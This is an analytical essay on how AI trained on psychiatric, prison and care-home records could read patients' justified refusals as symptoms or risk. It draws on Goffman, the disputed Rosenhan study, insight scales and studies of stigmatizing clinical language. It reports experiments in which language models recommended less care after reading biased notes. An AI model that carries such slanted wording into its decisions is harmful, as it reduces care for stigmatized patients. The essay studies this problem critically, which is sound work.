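# How AI that optimises for compliance in care institutions could treat dissent as illness or risk

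## Total institutions and how they read resistance

Staff in psychiatric wards, prisons, nursing homes and residential homes for young people record whether the people there do as they are asked, logging refused doses, missed meals, broken rules and fights. Managers and clinicians read these logs when deciding who gets leave, who moves to a stricter unit and who goes home. Developers now train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on similar records, mostly to predict violence or reoffending. Such a system might classify a reasonable objection as a symptom or use it to raise a person's risk score. Most systems in use do not try to increase compliance directly, so this concern is partly about software that institutions could build but mostly have not.

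In an invented but ordinary case, a woman on a locked psychiatric ward refuses her evening tablet. She tells the nurse that last night's dose left her too drowsy to follow her review meeting this morning, and that she wants to see the doctor before she takes another. The nurse can mark a refused dose on the drug chart. In the free-text notes, the nurse could give the woman's reason in full, or write "non-compliant with medication" or "irritable, lacks insight", meaning that in the nurse's judgement she does not recognise her illness or her need for treatment. If she raises her voice and staff hold her down to inject her, they will also fill in an incident form, possibly under "aggression". Staff on the ward could accept any of these entries as accurate, but only the full note would include her reason for refusing.

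Compliance means doing what staff or rules require, whether or not the person agrees. A compliance measure is a number based on records of obedience or refusal, such as doses taken, orders followed or incidents logged. The woman's refusal is dissent, meaning a refusal or protest that expresses a reason she holds about how staff treat her. Many refusals are not dissent, such as when people refuse tablets because they are confused or half asleep, but staff mark them the same way on the chart. Pathologizing her refusal means treating it as a sign of illness or dangerousness instead of answering the reason behind it.

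A risk score is an estimate of how likely a person is to do something, such as assault someone, within a set time. The model that produces it learns to predict a recorded outcome, called the training target, which may differ from the outcome people care about. A developer who wants to predict assaults usually has to use incident forms marked "assault" instead, and staff decide whether to fill in each form.

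### Goffman's hospital

Erving Goffman's *Asylums* (1961) gives the standard account of why staff would record the woman's refusal as a fact about her. Goffman, a sociologist, spent a year in the mid-1950s at St. Elizabeths, a federal psychiatric hospital in Washington with more than 7,000 patients. He worked as an aide to the athletic director and wandered the wards without keys. Only a handful of administrators knew his real purpose, as the psychiatrist Matthew Gambino recounts in *Erving Goffman's Asylums and Institutional Culture in the Mid-twentieth-century United States*.

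Goffman called the hospital a total institution, a place where people live, eat and spend their days under one authority, cut off from outside life. Most adults sleep, play and work in different places, with different companions and under different authorities, and Goffman described total institutions as breaking down those barriers. People go through the day in a large group, and staff treat them all alike. Officials set a tight timetable as part of a single plan that supposedly serves the institution's official aims. His examples include homes for the aged, mental hospitals, prisons, barracks, boarding schools and monasteries. He hesitated over orphanages, because a child who grows up inside has no earlier way of life for the institution to take away. That doubt hardly applies to a teenager who enters residential care at fourteen.

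Staff go home after their shift while inmates stay, and the two groups know each other mainly as stereotypes. Staff also control communication between the groups. Goffman quotes a study of one hospital ward where attendants decided which patients could speak to the doctor. Patients with few privileges and no physical complaint almost never got through unless the doctor asked for them. The attendants called patients who kept trying names such as "nuisances" and "bird dogs".

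Obedience earns small rewards, such as coffee on the ward, a better bed or an unsupervised walk outside. Adults outside the institution already have most of these, so privileges in the hospital Goffman studied mainly restored what patients had lost. Attendants could also take the rewards back, lock a patient in a room, or threaten to put him on the list for electroshock. Goffman thought the system won co-operation from "persons who often have cause to be unco-operative". Hospitals and prisons later ran such schemes as formal policy. His remark makes it hard to read compliance as a sign of recovery, because a patient may behave well just to get the rewards.

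Rule-breaking is just as hard to interpret. Staff and inmates both recognised a standard list of offences, which they called "messing up": fights, drunkenness, gambling, insubordination, attempted suicide and joining a riot. Staff usually attributed these to bad character or "sickness", but inmates had many reasons for them. A count of offences would not distinguish between a man who messed up because staff had broken an informal understanding with the inmates and one who did so because he dreaded his release and did not want to admit it.

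Looping is Goffman's term for the process in which a person's reaction to how the institution treats them becomes grounds for more of the same treatment. It starts when staff impose something humiliating and the person complies but protects some self-respect by sulking, muttering or leaving out the "sir". Most people in authority outside an institution let that pass, but staff inside may treat it as a fresh offence and punish it, which gives the person something new to react to. Looping can also run across settings, because the same staff see the whole of a person's life. In Goffman's example, a patient writes a bitter letter to a sibling, who forwards it to the hospital, where it goes into his file. When he later presents himself calmly at a case conference, someone produces the letter.

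Kathleen Jones and Fowles (1984) put this more strongly in *Total institutions*. On their reading, staff take the mere fact of defence as proof of guilt, and may use any failure to co-operate as an excuse to detain someone longer. Under Goffman's narrower definition, the defensive response becomes the next thing staff attack, whether or not anyone thinks it proves something.

On a psychiatric ward the loop takes a medical form, which Goffman explained by the pressures on the doctor. In ordinary medicine a doctor learns from the troubles a patient reports (symptoms, in Goffman's usage) and from what the doctor observes directly (signs). If a psychiatrist treats a patient's demand to go home as a report, he is in the position of a jailer arguing with a prisoner, which he did not train for. He is therefore under pressure to treat the demand as a sign, behaviour that tells him about the illness.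 Almost anything can be read this way. Staff told patients who claimed to be sane that they would not be in hospital if they weren't sick, and when a patient turned down a discharge, staff took that as illness too.

The case record then preserves these interpretations. An angry exchange with an official was recorded as "aggressivity", as if it were a trait of the patient. Long-term patients were described as "mute" when nurses had stopped approaching them, though they would have answered. Howard Becker (2007), in *The Politics of Presentation*, argued that the ready-made words for describing inmates carry the view of the people who confine them. Goffman also watched a therapist respond to a Black patient who complained about race relations in a partly segregated hospital. The therapist told the man to ask himself why he, among all the Black patients present, had chosen that moment to express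 the feeling, and what that could mean about him as a person. The reply did not address the segregation. Goffman called the example relatively extreme.

### The argument in four premises

Put records like these next to a machine-learning system and an argument suggests itself:

1. Institutions record resistance as a trait of the person who resists.
2. AI systems learn from those records.
3. Optimising a compliance measure, which means choosing actions because they raise it, presses on justified objection as well as on harm.
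4. Staff review and appeals do not reliably correct the result.

If all four hold, a system that optimises for compliance would turn justified objections into symptoms or risk scores, and would tend to keep doing so after someone pointed out the mistake.

When the woman refuses her tablet, staff hold her down, she struggles, and a nurse files a form under "aggression". A model trained on many such forms would learn that refusals tend to come before aggression. That pattern is really in the forms, but the model could not detect that staff had restrained the patient in between. The next patient who refuses a tablet would get a higher score. Staff who see the score might approach him in a group of four, and he would react to that. This would be looping, with the score as one of its steps. It is an inference from how such models work, and Goffman's fieldwork cannot confirm it.

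The strength of the evidence for the four premises varies widely. Sociologists have observed staff treating resistance as a personal trait in particular hospitals at particular times. A given system's documentation should show whether it learned from records that describe resistance this way. The claim about optimising is the most speculative of the four, since most systems now in use predict violence or reoffending and leave the choice of action to staff. The argument also depends heavily on the claim about review. If appeals worked quickly and well, a system that mislabelled objectors would still create a good deal of paperwork, but it would do much less lasting harm.

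### Rosenhan's pseudopatients

The most famous support for the claim about records is an experiment that nobody should now rely on. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places*, the psychologist David Rosenhan (1973) reported that he and seven other people, none with a history of serious psychiatric symptoms, got into 12 American hospitals by complaining of voices that said "empty", "hollow" and "thud". Once on the ward, they stopped faking symptoms. By his account, staff diagnosed schizophrenia at every admission but one, kept them for between 7 and 52 days (19 on average), and never discovered the pretence. During the first three stays, however, 35 of the 118 patients on the admissions wards voiced suspicions.

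Several details in Rosenhan's study closely fit Goffman's account. One pseudopatient kept a diary of the ward, and a nurse's daily note on him read "Patient engages in writing behavior". Another nurse asked a man pacing the corridor whether he was nervous, and he said he was bored. When a real patient lost his temper after an attendant had mistreated him, staff might blame a family visit or another patient, but Rosenhan reports that they never blamed themselves or the hospital. The pseudopatients also approached staff with polite questions, such as when they would be eligible for grounds privileges. Psychiatrists walked on, looking away, in 71 per cent of 185 attempts and stopped to talk in 4 per cent. In a follow-up, Rosenhan warned a sceptical teaching hospital to expect impostors. He sent none, but over three months 41 of 193 new patients were confidently identified as impostors by at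 least one member of staff.

Even at face value, the study offers less evidence about resistance than its reputation suggests. The pseudopatients wanted to get out, so they set out to be "paragons of cooperation", and nurses described them as friendly and co-operative. They avoided swallowing their pills but did not openly refuse them. The only evidence on protest is therefore anecdotes about other patients' outbursts, and the study does not report how many outbursts there were or how often staff identified the cause correctly. The "writing behavior" note is also ambiguous. Rosenhan took it to mean that the nurse saw a symptom, but a tired nurse filling in a daily sheet might have written the same words.

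There are good reasons to doubt Rosenhan's study. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer called it "pseudoscience presented as science" in *More on Pseudoscience in Science and the Case for Psychiatric Diagnosis* (1976). He thought it proved that psychiatrists do not detect people who fake symptoms, which he found unremarkable. The journalist Susannah Cahalan raised more serious doubts in her book *The Great Pretender* (2019), for which she examined Rosenhan's files. According to the notes from his own admission, Rosenhan told the doctor much more than was in the published script, and talked of suicide. Cahalan could trace only two other participants. One was Harry Lando, a ninth volunteer who had found his hospital stay a good experience and whom Rosenhan had left out of the results.

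The sociologist Andrew Scull (2020), in *How a fraudulent experiment set psychiatry back decades*, called Rosenhan's study one of the greatest scientific frauds of recent history. Cahalan was more guarded, and the New York Journal of Books' review of *The Great Pretender* describes her final verdict as "somewhat tempered". Even *Pro-psychiatry and psychiatric diagnosis* (2024), a post on a critical-psychiatry blog, accepts that Rosenhan at least exaggerated.

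With six of the eight pseudopatients untraced, the figures of 19 days and 71 per cent are not usable as measurements. At least one admission was real, Rosenhan's own, though he gave the hospital a more alarming story than he published. Some descriptions of ward life also remain, and they resemble what Goffman and the hospital studies he quoted had already recorded. The claim that institutions record resistance as a trait therefore has to rest on older, unquantified observations instead of its best-known experiment. Readers will still encounter the experiment, because it is widely cited. *Rosenhan Pseudopatient Study* (Ruscio, 2015) put its citations at 867 by the end of 2012, and *Rosenhan revisited* (Scull, 2023) found that authors still cite it hundreds of times a year.

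### How far Goffman's hospital generalises

Gambino searched the archives of St. Elizabeths and found a livelier place than Goffman described in *Asylums*. Patients ran two newspapers, in which they attacked the loss of their right to vote and the rule against reading their own medical records. An administrator counted a dozen patient-government groups by 1956. An internal survey in 1958 found 28 therapy groups, and some patients wrote that the sessions helped them, whereas Goffman saw group therapy as a method of indoctrination. In the 1960s, men in the forensic division successfully lobbied for looser visiting rules, a parole ward and a library. Staff at this hospital therefore sometimes responded to patients' complaints rather than treating them as symptoms.

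Gambino adds that *Asylums* never lets patients speak directly, and that Goffman read any negotiation between patients and staff as collusion. This is close to the fault Goffman found in psychiatrists, who could fit whatever a patient did into their scheme. Gambino also acknowledges the limits of his own evidence. The patients who felt most as Goffman described were the least likely to write for a newspaper, and the reforms reached the acute wards more than the long-stay ones. St. Elizabeths also spent more per patient than nearly any other hospital in the country, so poorer hospitals may well have looked more like *Asylums* than it did.

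How much this damages the theory depends on what kind of theory it is. Jones and Fowles treat the total institution as an ideal type, a deliberately sharpened picture to compare real places against, and they point out that no institution is completely closed, since inspectors, visitors, students and workmen come and go. Goffman similarly wrote that none of the features he listed is unique to total institutions and that none is found in all of them. Researchers can use an ideal type to decide what to look for on a ward, but not to estimate how often it happens. The argument about AI depends on that frequency, because a model trained on records in which one refusal in fifty was labelled "aggression" would behave very differently from one trained on records in which half were.

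Later fieldwork also found more contact between wards and the outside world. Alan Quirk, Paul Lelliott and Clive Seale (2006), in *The permeable institution*, studied three acute psychiatric wards in London where most patients stayed briefly and kept in contact with people outside. They proposed the "permeable institution" as a better model for such places. This openness helps a patient who wants a hearing, since she can ring her sister or a solicitor, but it does less to counter what is in her file. Iain MacKenzie and Porter, in *Totalizing Institutions, Critique and Resistance*, argue that control now follows people from one institution to the next, so that a person outside the hospital is "still a patient". Their argument is theoretical and not based on fieldwork, but records that move between a ward, a clinic and a court would extend control in just that way.

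In *The Promise of Total Institutions in the Sociology of Organizations*, Mikaela Sundberg (2024) compared French Foreign Legion regiments with Cistercian monasteries and warned against treating repression as intrinsic to total institutions. Monks and legionnaires choose to enter in order to submit, and she expects them to have less reason to work against the institution's aims than people locked in by others. The worry about dissent therefore applies most strongly to prisons and locked wards, but also to nursing homes whose residents did not choose to be there and cannot easily leave.

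### The deliberate case

An institution can treat dissent as illness without anyone wanting to silence a patient, but in the Soviet Union some people did want to. From the 1960s, psychiatrists there diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness that supposedly advanced so slowly that the patient could look well. Its recognised signs included "reformist delusions". The poet Natalya Gorbanevskaya, who had joined the Red Square protest against the invasion of Czechoslovakia in August 1968, received the diagnosis and spent time in a special psychiatric hospital in Kazan. On paper this resembles what Goffman saw in Washington, where patients' reasons for objecting were also treated as features of their minds, but the Soviet state used the diagnosis to silence dissidents.

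Even there, the line between intended and unintended is not entirely clear. The American psychiatrist Walter Reich argued in the 1980s that many Soviet psychiatrists had come to believe the diagnosis, because a person who threw away a career for a protest really did seem ill to them. A doctor could therefore sign the form sincerely even if the security police were entirely cynical.

Whether an institution intends to treat dissent as illness matters most for the remedy. The Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association in 1983, when expulsion looked likely, after years of campaigning by people who could name the hospitals and doctors involved. That kind of campaign needs someone to blame, but Goffman described the kind of therapy that turned the segregation complaint back on the patient as "no doubt not intentional", and a search for bad motives on that ward would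 probably have found none.

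## The "noncompliant" label and the idea of lacking insight

A nurse who writes "noncompliant" in a psychiatric patient's notes is using a term from general medicine. Blackwell recalls in *Compliance and the Therapeutic Alliance* that "patient compliance" replaced "patient drop out" as a subject heading in Index Medicus, then the standard index of medical papers, in 1975. A few years later, researchers settled on defining compliance as the extent to which a patient's behaviour coincides with medical or health advice. This definition doesn't depend on whether the advice is good, so a patient who ignores bad advice still counts as noncompliant.

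### The case against "compliance"

By 1988 researchers had published more than 4,000 papers on compliance in two decades, but they still could not say confidently what made patients noncompliant. Trostle (1988), in *Medical compliance as an ideology*, argued that the subject stayed popular because compliance is an ideology that both assumes and justifies the doctor's authority. If the doctor's instructions are the standard, any departure from them looks like the patient's failing, and researchers look for its causes in the patient. A large literature on patients who fail to follow instructions then makes closer medical supervision look necessary. Trostle traced the idea to the early twentieth century, when doctors fought for and won control over the technology of infant feeding, though they never gained complete control over other health products.

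Thousands of inconclusive papers do not prove Trostle right about ideology, because people might stop taking tablets for so many unrelated reasons that there is no common cause to find. *The meaning of medications* (Conrad, 1985) offers some support for this explanation. Conrad drew on 80 long interviews with people who had epilepsy, and looked at why they took their tablets as well as why they didn't. Side effects and doubts about the drug were only part of the reason they didn't. People also stopped to test whether they still needed the drug, or cut down because they disliked depending on it. Some wanted to avoid the stigma of taking it, and others adjusted their doses to fit their daily lives. Conrad called this self-regulation, and thought that what a doctor sees as noncompliance may be "a form of asserting control over one's disorder".

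Interviews like these cannot show how common each reason is, or whether people were wise to act on it. Someone who stops an epilepsy drug as a test may have a seizure while driving. Conrad's account also needs adjusting for a locked ward, because a person at home can experiment with tablets in private, but an inpatient has to do it in front of a nurse, who records it on the drug chart as a refusal.

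According to Pollock, in *Evidence based medicine*, the first compliance researchers held that doctors could expect compliance only if the treatment was known to work, the diagnosis was accurate and the patient had given informed consent. If staff medicate a woman against her will, she cannot be noncompliant on those terms, because she never consented. But a drug chart has no place to record those conditions, and a nurse does not have to check them before marking a dose as refused.

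### Adherence and concordance

Many clinicians now prefer "adherence", which sounds less like obedience than "compliance" does, but the definition has hardly changed. Modi and Smith, in *Adherence to Anti-Seizure Medications*, define adherence in almost the same words that earlier researchers used for compliance, except that they write "person" instead of "patient".

"Concordance", a term British pharmacists promoted from the late 1990s, was a bigger departure from "compliance". It means an agreement that patient and prescriber reach by discussing their views, so it describes a consultation rather than a person. A patient can turn down a drug after a proper discussion without anyone having failed. But concordance is harder to record, because staff can't tick it off at a medicine round as they can a missed dose.

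Hospital notes suggest that clinicians mostly use the newer term "nonadherence" alongside "noncompliance", not in place of it. Himmelstein, Bates and Zhou (2022), in *Examination of Stigmatizing Language in the Electronic Health Record*, searched 48,651 admission notes from one American hospital. They found "nonadherence" 562 times and "noncompliance" 488 times, and counted both as stigmatizing. "Nonadherence" was also significantly more likely to appear in notes about Black patients than in notes about White patients, which suggests that the new term did not remove the attitudes behind the old one.

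### How refusal lowers an insight score

In psychiatry, a refusal can also count as evidence that the patient lacks insight. In *Insight and Psychosis*, Anthony David (1990) proposed that insight has three overlapping parts: recognising that one has a mental illness, relabelling delusions and hallucinations as abnormal, and complying with treatment. His scoring schedule has a maximum of 14 points, including up to four for treatment. A patient gets two points for accepting treatment, even passively, and up to two more for asking for it unprompted. A patient who sometimes accepts it and occasionally questions the need for it gets one point for acceptance. If the patient never accepts treatment, the interviewer enters a zero and asks why, but the answer does not change the score.

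A woman who says she has a mental illness, gives a sensible account of it and recognises her voices as part of it can therefore score at most 10 out of 14 if she always refuses treatment, however good her reasons. David's diagram of the three parts also seems to put her outside "complete insight". It groups together reservations about medication that rest on "reasonable or mistaken information", although she and her doctor would be arguing about which of the two hers was.

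David partly recognised this problem. He warned that the link between insight and compliance becomes "misleadingly circular" when a request for treatment serves as evidence of insight. He gave the example of a 27-year-old man who asked for a psychiatrist because he believed electricity was building up in his brain and knew that psychiatrists used shock therapy. David also cited a study of 100 people with chronic schizophrenia, in which 14 of the 31 who showed some insight kept to their medication, as did 12 of the other 69. He concluded that awareness and compliance were separate but overlapping, yet he included both in the total insight score.

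Later authors have renamed the third part. *Insight into schizophrenia* lists it as adherence to treatment, and *Clinical Correlates of Poor Insight in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* lists it as acknowledging the need for treatment. The second name does change the idea, since a person can acknowledge the need for treatment and still refuse a particular drug.

The Birchwood Insight Scale, a 1990s questionnaire, covers beliefs in this way, and disagreement still lowers the score. *Determinants of Quality of Life and Treatment Satisfaction*, a study of involuntary inpatients with both a mental illness and an addiction, describes the scoring. Four of the eight items concern the need for treatment, each item is worth up to two points, and a total of 9 or more indicates good insight. A patient who gets full marks on the other four items but none on these scores 8, so she can miss the threshold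 by disagreeing with her doctors only about treatment.

Curk, Gurbai and Freyenhagen (2020), in *Removing Compliance*, found that most of the main scales for insight give better scores to patients who accept treatment. One of the earliest is a single seven-level item on the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale, a standard rating of schizophrenia symptoms. On their reading, a patient who denies being ill and denies needing treatment, but takes it anyway, is at level 6, while one who refuses it is at level 7, the worst. So a patient who takes a drug she thinks is pointless is rated as having more insight than one who refuses it for the same reason. The scale's wording for level 7 also describes a patient who explains treatment in delusional terms, such as punishment, which makes the gap between the two levels less odd than they suggest. Ivana Marková and colleagues, by contrast, took the treatment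 items out of their 1992 scale because they saw no theoretical reason to include them.

Most have kept them, or something close. *Instruments for assessing insight in psychosis* (Hazan, Tayfur and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 scales and still defined insight as including a perceived need for treatment. It notes that an expanded version of David's schedule distinguishes involuntary from voluntary patients, and treats this as evidence that the schedule is valid. But many people become involuntary patients because they refused admission or treatment, so a scale that gives points for accepting treatment would tend to separate the two groups even if its other items measured nothing.

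Clinicians rarely fill in these scales on an ordinary ward, so a developer who collects psychiatric records is more likely to find the phrase "lacks insight" in the notes, with no score and no indication of how the writer reached that judgement. The scoring rules therefore matter less than the habit of thought behind them. Curk and colleagues cite interviews in which psychiatrists consistently treated compliance as proof of insight. They also cite a study of mental health tribunals, the panels that review detention, in which noncompliance was the most common reason given for refusing discharge.

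### Unawareness and relapse

Some patients really are unaware that they are ill. David described a man who was sure he had a power station inside him, with workers and cooling towers, even though he knew this was impossible. In a 1973 World Health Organization study, 97 per cent of people with recent schizophrenia lacked insight. The raters looked at whether a patient vigorously denied being disturbed, so the figure does not depend on anyone refusing a drug. Awareness also has practical value. In one follow-up of 38 outpatients, 24 noticed when a relapse was starting, and 22 of them avoided hospital, compared with 7 of the 14 who did not notice.

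In a later paper, *Insight and psychosis: the next 30 years*, David (2019) responded to critics who say that insight is merely agreeing with the doctor. He noted that a patient's family, and other people who have had the same illness, may also think the patient is unwell, and they do not have the doctor's power. This is a fair point, though relatives are not always neutral. In Goffman's example, a sibling sent the patient's bitter letter to the hospital. David also advised clinicians to trace the patient's arguments instead of simply announcing that insight is absent. A patient who says that conspirators want to drug him for no reason is not weighing up the treatment, but one who has lived without medication before and describes realistic plans for doing so again gives a tribunal something to discuss, even if his doctor thinks that stopping caused his last relapse. The legal test of decision-making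 capacity similarly concerns how a person uses and weighs information.

Stopping antipsychotic drugs is also risky. Howes, Kapi and Bukala (2025), in *Does relapse matter?*, cite more than 90 randomised trials, as well as large population studies, in which people who stayed on the drugs had roughly half the relapse risk of those who stopped. Continuing treatment prevents about one relapse for every three people treated. *Benefits and risks of antipsychotic discontinuation* cites a study in which 97 per cent of patients relapsed within two years, even though they had been stable on injections for two or three years and their dose had been lowered slowly. Withdrawal may cause some relapses after stopping. *Helping people to discontinue antipsychotics* cites an analysis in which half the relapses came within three months of the switch to placebo, and others in which slower tapering lowered the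 risk. However, a recent reanalysis of trials of one drug found that the speed of tapering made no difference.

Howes and colleagues also discuss how much lasting damage a relapse does. In the British RADAR trial, more than 250 people with long-standing psychosis either reduced their medication gradually or stayed on it. Over two years, 82 of them relapsed. At the end, those 82 were not measurably worse than the others in symptoms, social functioning or quality of life. But the trial excluded anyone under a legal order to take medication, so it left out many people on locked wards. A quarter of the reduction group spent time in hospital.

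These figures give staff good reason to worry when a patient refuses a tablet, and to tell her why, but they don't show that her own reason is false. If three people must take a drug to prevent one relapse, the other two get its side effects without that benefit, and no validated method can predict which group a patient will be in. Howes and colleagues call the decision "highly personal". *Is it Possible To Identify Patients After Their First Hospitalization* lists side effects, stigma and lack of insight among the reasons people go without antipsychotics, and of these only lack of insight is a failure to recognise illness.

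### Counting the words in hospital records

If the "noncompliant" label depended only on what patients do, its use should not vary much by race once researchers allow for illness and circumstances. Sun, Oliwa and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Patient Descriptors*, examined 40,113 notes on 18,459 patients at a Chicago medical centre, written between January 2019 and October 2020. They looked for 15 descriptors, including "noncompliant", "refuse", "agitated" and "combative". They first sorted 6,818 sentences by hand to train a program to exclude irrelevant uses, such as "non-adherent bandage". About 8 per cent of patients had at least one negative descriptor in their notes, including about 11 per cent of Black patients and 4 per cent of White patients. After adjustment for age, insurance, other illnesses and several further factors, the odds for Black patients were 2.54 times those for White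 patients. Leaving out everyone with a psychiatric, substance-use or delirium diagnosis raised the ratio to 2.88, so those diagnoses do not explain the gap.

Himmelstein and colleagues found a much smaller gap in the same direction. Their notes came from 2018 and covered 29,783 patients. Stigmatizing language appeared in 2.5 per cent of the notes, and the share was 0.67 percentage points higher for Black patients than for White patients. The 2.5 per cent figure is hard to interpret because their word list includes "failure", which occurred 25,899 times, no doubt often in phrases like "heart failure", so the figure presumably comes from a narrower count.

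In *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*, Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) applied a trained classifier to Boston intensive-care records from 2001 to 2012. They counted stigmatizing labels and doubt markers, which are words such as "claims" or "insists" that cast doubt on what a patient reports and may be a written form of testimonial injustice. Black patients received labels at 1.16 times the rate of White patients. Differences by diagnosis were larger, with rate ratios of 2.11 for mood disorders and 3.82 for post-traumatic stress disorder. The ratio for schizophrenia, the diagnosis closest to the concern about locked wards, was 1.40, but only 32 patients had that diagnosis and the result was compatible with no difference. Nurses used labels at 1.40 times the rate of physicians, and social workers at 2.25 times. Some developers use nurses' notes to predict violence on wards.

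A few unusually harsh writers do not seem to be the cause. In Himmelstein and colleagues' data, who wrote a note explained almost none of the variation. Walker and colleagues found that both kinds of wording clustered far more by patient than by author. One explanation is that staff read earlier notes and copy from them, so a description persists, much as old judgements did in the case files of the hospital Goffman studied. Another is that some patients do refuse more often, and several members of staff independently record it.

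The counts cannot settle that, because none of the three teams checked whether a patient had refused or why. A note of "refused" may be accurate. Sun and colleagues suggest that racial differences in compliance often come from distrust of medicine or lack of money, and that using the label then blames patients for things outside their control. All three studies used general hospital records, so they provide no rate for psychiatric wards, prisons or care homes.

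### From the chart to the language model

Large language models, AI systems that read and write text, now draft clinical notes as well as interpret them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of notes that AI tools had drafted from recorded consultations at outpatient clinics in California with the versions clinicians finally signed. Terms from a list of 251 stigmatizing expressions were less common in the drafts (21.4 per cent of sections) than in the signed versions (24.0 per cent). Clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times, and they added "apparently" 853 times.

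The percentages mean little because the list is so broad. "Control" and "believes" make up about half of all the matches in the drafts, and even "non-alcoholic" counts as a match. The direction of the edits is more informative, at least for words like "refused". It suggests that a doctor who checks an AI draft will not necessarily make it fairer to the patient. An AI tool that drafts from a conversation also has the patient's own words to work from, unlike a system that reads only old notes.

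Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intolerance*, tested how a model responds to the wording of patient notes. They invented cases of sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, then wrote versions with the same clinical facts but wording that doubted, blamed or disparaged the patient. In one neutral version, a man has been unable to take his diuretics consistently because of difficulties getting to the pharmacy. In the blaming version, he is "intermittently noncompliant" because of "trouble" getting there. The note itself puts "trouble" in quotation marks, so the writer gives the man's reason while signalling that readers need not believe it.

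Nine models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, chose among four treatment options for each case. All nine tended to recommend less care after reading the stigmatizing versions. A single stigmatizing sentence shifted the choices significantly, and more sentences shifted them further. The wording affected the choices far more than the patient's stated race, age or gender. For cirrhosis and fibromyalgia, the option offering the least care was only to remind the patient that adherence was important.

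Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Letting the model reason longer before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it. Asking it to rewrite the note in neutral language before deciding worked less well. This second result is the experiment's closest evidence on summaries, since a model that cannot remove the slant from a note when told to may well carry it into a summary. However, neither team tested how models summarise old records.

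Real records are messier than these cases, and the main test minimised the models' reasoning or switched it off, so a hospital system might do better or worse. Earlier experiments found that human doctors also treat pain less aggressively after reading stigmatizing notes, so the models were reproducing a known human fault. The study included no psychiatric conditions, and its scoring assumed that more care is better. On a locked ward, a model could instead recommend more treatment than a patient labelled "noncompliant" wants, including a forced injection.

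## Telling dissent apart from symptoms and danger

When the woman on the locked ward refuses her evening tablet, her nurse can ask three questions:

1. Does the refusal express a reason she holds about her treatment?
2. Does she have decision-making capacity, meaning the ability to understand, weigh and communicate this particular decision?
3. Does the refusal threaten anyone, including her?

If a person has a reason for refusing, the refusal is dissent, even if the reason is bad. Staff can then agree with the reason or argue against it.

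The questions need separate answers because the answers can combine in any way. A patient with a good reason and full capacity may still throw a chair, while another who lacks capacity and has no reason anyone can find may threaten nobody. A diagnosis doesn't settle any of these questions. Suppose a man in a manic episode shouts at staff because they have lost his phone. His shouting is both a symptom and dissent. The mania may well explain why he is so loud, but staff did lose his phone, and treating the mania won't resolve that complaint.

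### The capacity standard

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 defines capacity as the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A person lacks it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Assessors must presume capacity until they have evidence against it, and an unwise choice alone isn't enough evidence.

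Even a seriously deluded patient can meet this standard. In *Re C*, a 1994 case that shaped the later Act, a man with paranoid schizophrenia in a high-security hospital refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous leg. One of his delusions was that he'd had an international career in medicine. The judge ruled that he could refuse, because his delusions did not stop him from understanding and weighing the choice.

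"Use or weigh" is the part of the test most open to abuse, because an assessor can easily take a patient's rejection of her diagnosis as proof that she cannot weigh the treatment. Someone who denies ever having been unwell may be unable to weigh the risk of becoming unwell again. But a patient who rejects her diagnosis can still weigh that risk. She might say that she spent two months in hospital the last time she stopped the drug, and that she would rather risk another two months than sleep through every morning.

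In England and Wales, doctors can medicate a detained patient for a mental disorder even if she has capacity and refuses. If they do, an accurate note would say that she had capacity and they overrode her refusal, which is different from saying that she lacks insight.

### Four hard cases

The woman with the drowsy mornings has given her reason and can probably weigh it, and missing one tablet is unlikely to hurt anyone that evening. The risk over the following months is harder to judge. If she has attacked people in past relapses, her doctors have grounds to see her stopping for good as a threat, since it would make another relapse more likely. But she has only asked to see a doctor before the next dose. An earlier or smaller dose might remove her objection, so it matters whether the nurse records that she refused one tablet or that she refuses treatment.

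The man in the next room refuses the same drug because he believes the pharmacist has put a transmitter in it. His refusal is both dissent and a symptom, because he is objecting to how staff treat him and the objection comes from his illness. He probably lacks capacity for this decision, because his belief about the transmitter stops him weighing the drug's benefits, but that doesn't make him dangerous. If he adds that the drug makes his hands shake, a note reading "refused, delusional" would leave out a side effect that a doctor ought to check.

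Staff can also be wrong about what is a delusion. The US Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) sets the rules for assessing nursing-home residents. In its assessment manual, CMS (2024) tells staff not to code a belief as a delusion if nobody can show it to be false, or if the resident readily accepts another explanation. Under that standard, staff would struggle to dismiss as a delusion a patient's claim that they sedate him to keep the ward quiet.

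A resident with dementia who pushes a carer away at bath time may be unable to say why. The room may be cold, her shoulder may hurt when someone lifts her arm, or she may not recognise the person undressing her. Staff can test these guesses by warming the room, giving a painkiller beforehand or sending a carer she knows. If the pushing stops, they have fair evidence that she had a reason. She may well lack capacity to decide about washing, but her distress is still relevant when someone else chooses between a bath and a flannel wash for her. Pushing also puts the carer at risk of slipping on a wet floor, though the danger is usually small.

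A prisoner on hunger strike has usually announced his reason, and he endangers only his own life. Doctors still have to see him alone, because other prisoners may be pressing him to fast. They also have to see him early, because starvation can eventually destroy his capacity to make decisions. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Malta, an ethical code for doctors treating hunger strikers, rules out force-feeding someone who refused food while he had that capacity.

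English courts reached opposite results for two men with personality disorders who refused food. In the *Robb* case in the mid-1990s, a judge held that prison staff could lawfully respect a prisoner's refusal because he had capacity. In 2000 another judge upheld the force-feeding of the murderer Ian Brady, who had stopped eating after staff at a high-security hospital moved him to another ward by force. The judge found that Brady lacked capacity and that the hunger strike was a manifestation of his disorder, so feeding him counted as treatment. Brady also had a grievance about the move, which the hospital did not have to address before feeding him.

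### What the checklists record

Staff rarely write down answers to the three questions. They fill in standard forms, so anyone who later uses the data, including a developer training a model, can learn only what those forms have space for. The table marks what a rating on each form can show.

| Form and item | Reason | Capacity | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brøset Violence Checklist (BVC), six items | No | No, though it includes confusion | Yes, in three items |
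| Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), "unwillingness to follow directions" | No | No | Partly, since anger is enough |
| DASA, "negative attitudes" | No | No | Partly |
| Brief Psychiatric Rating Scale (BPRS), "uncooperativeness" | No | No | No |
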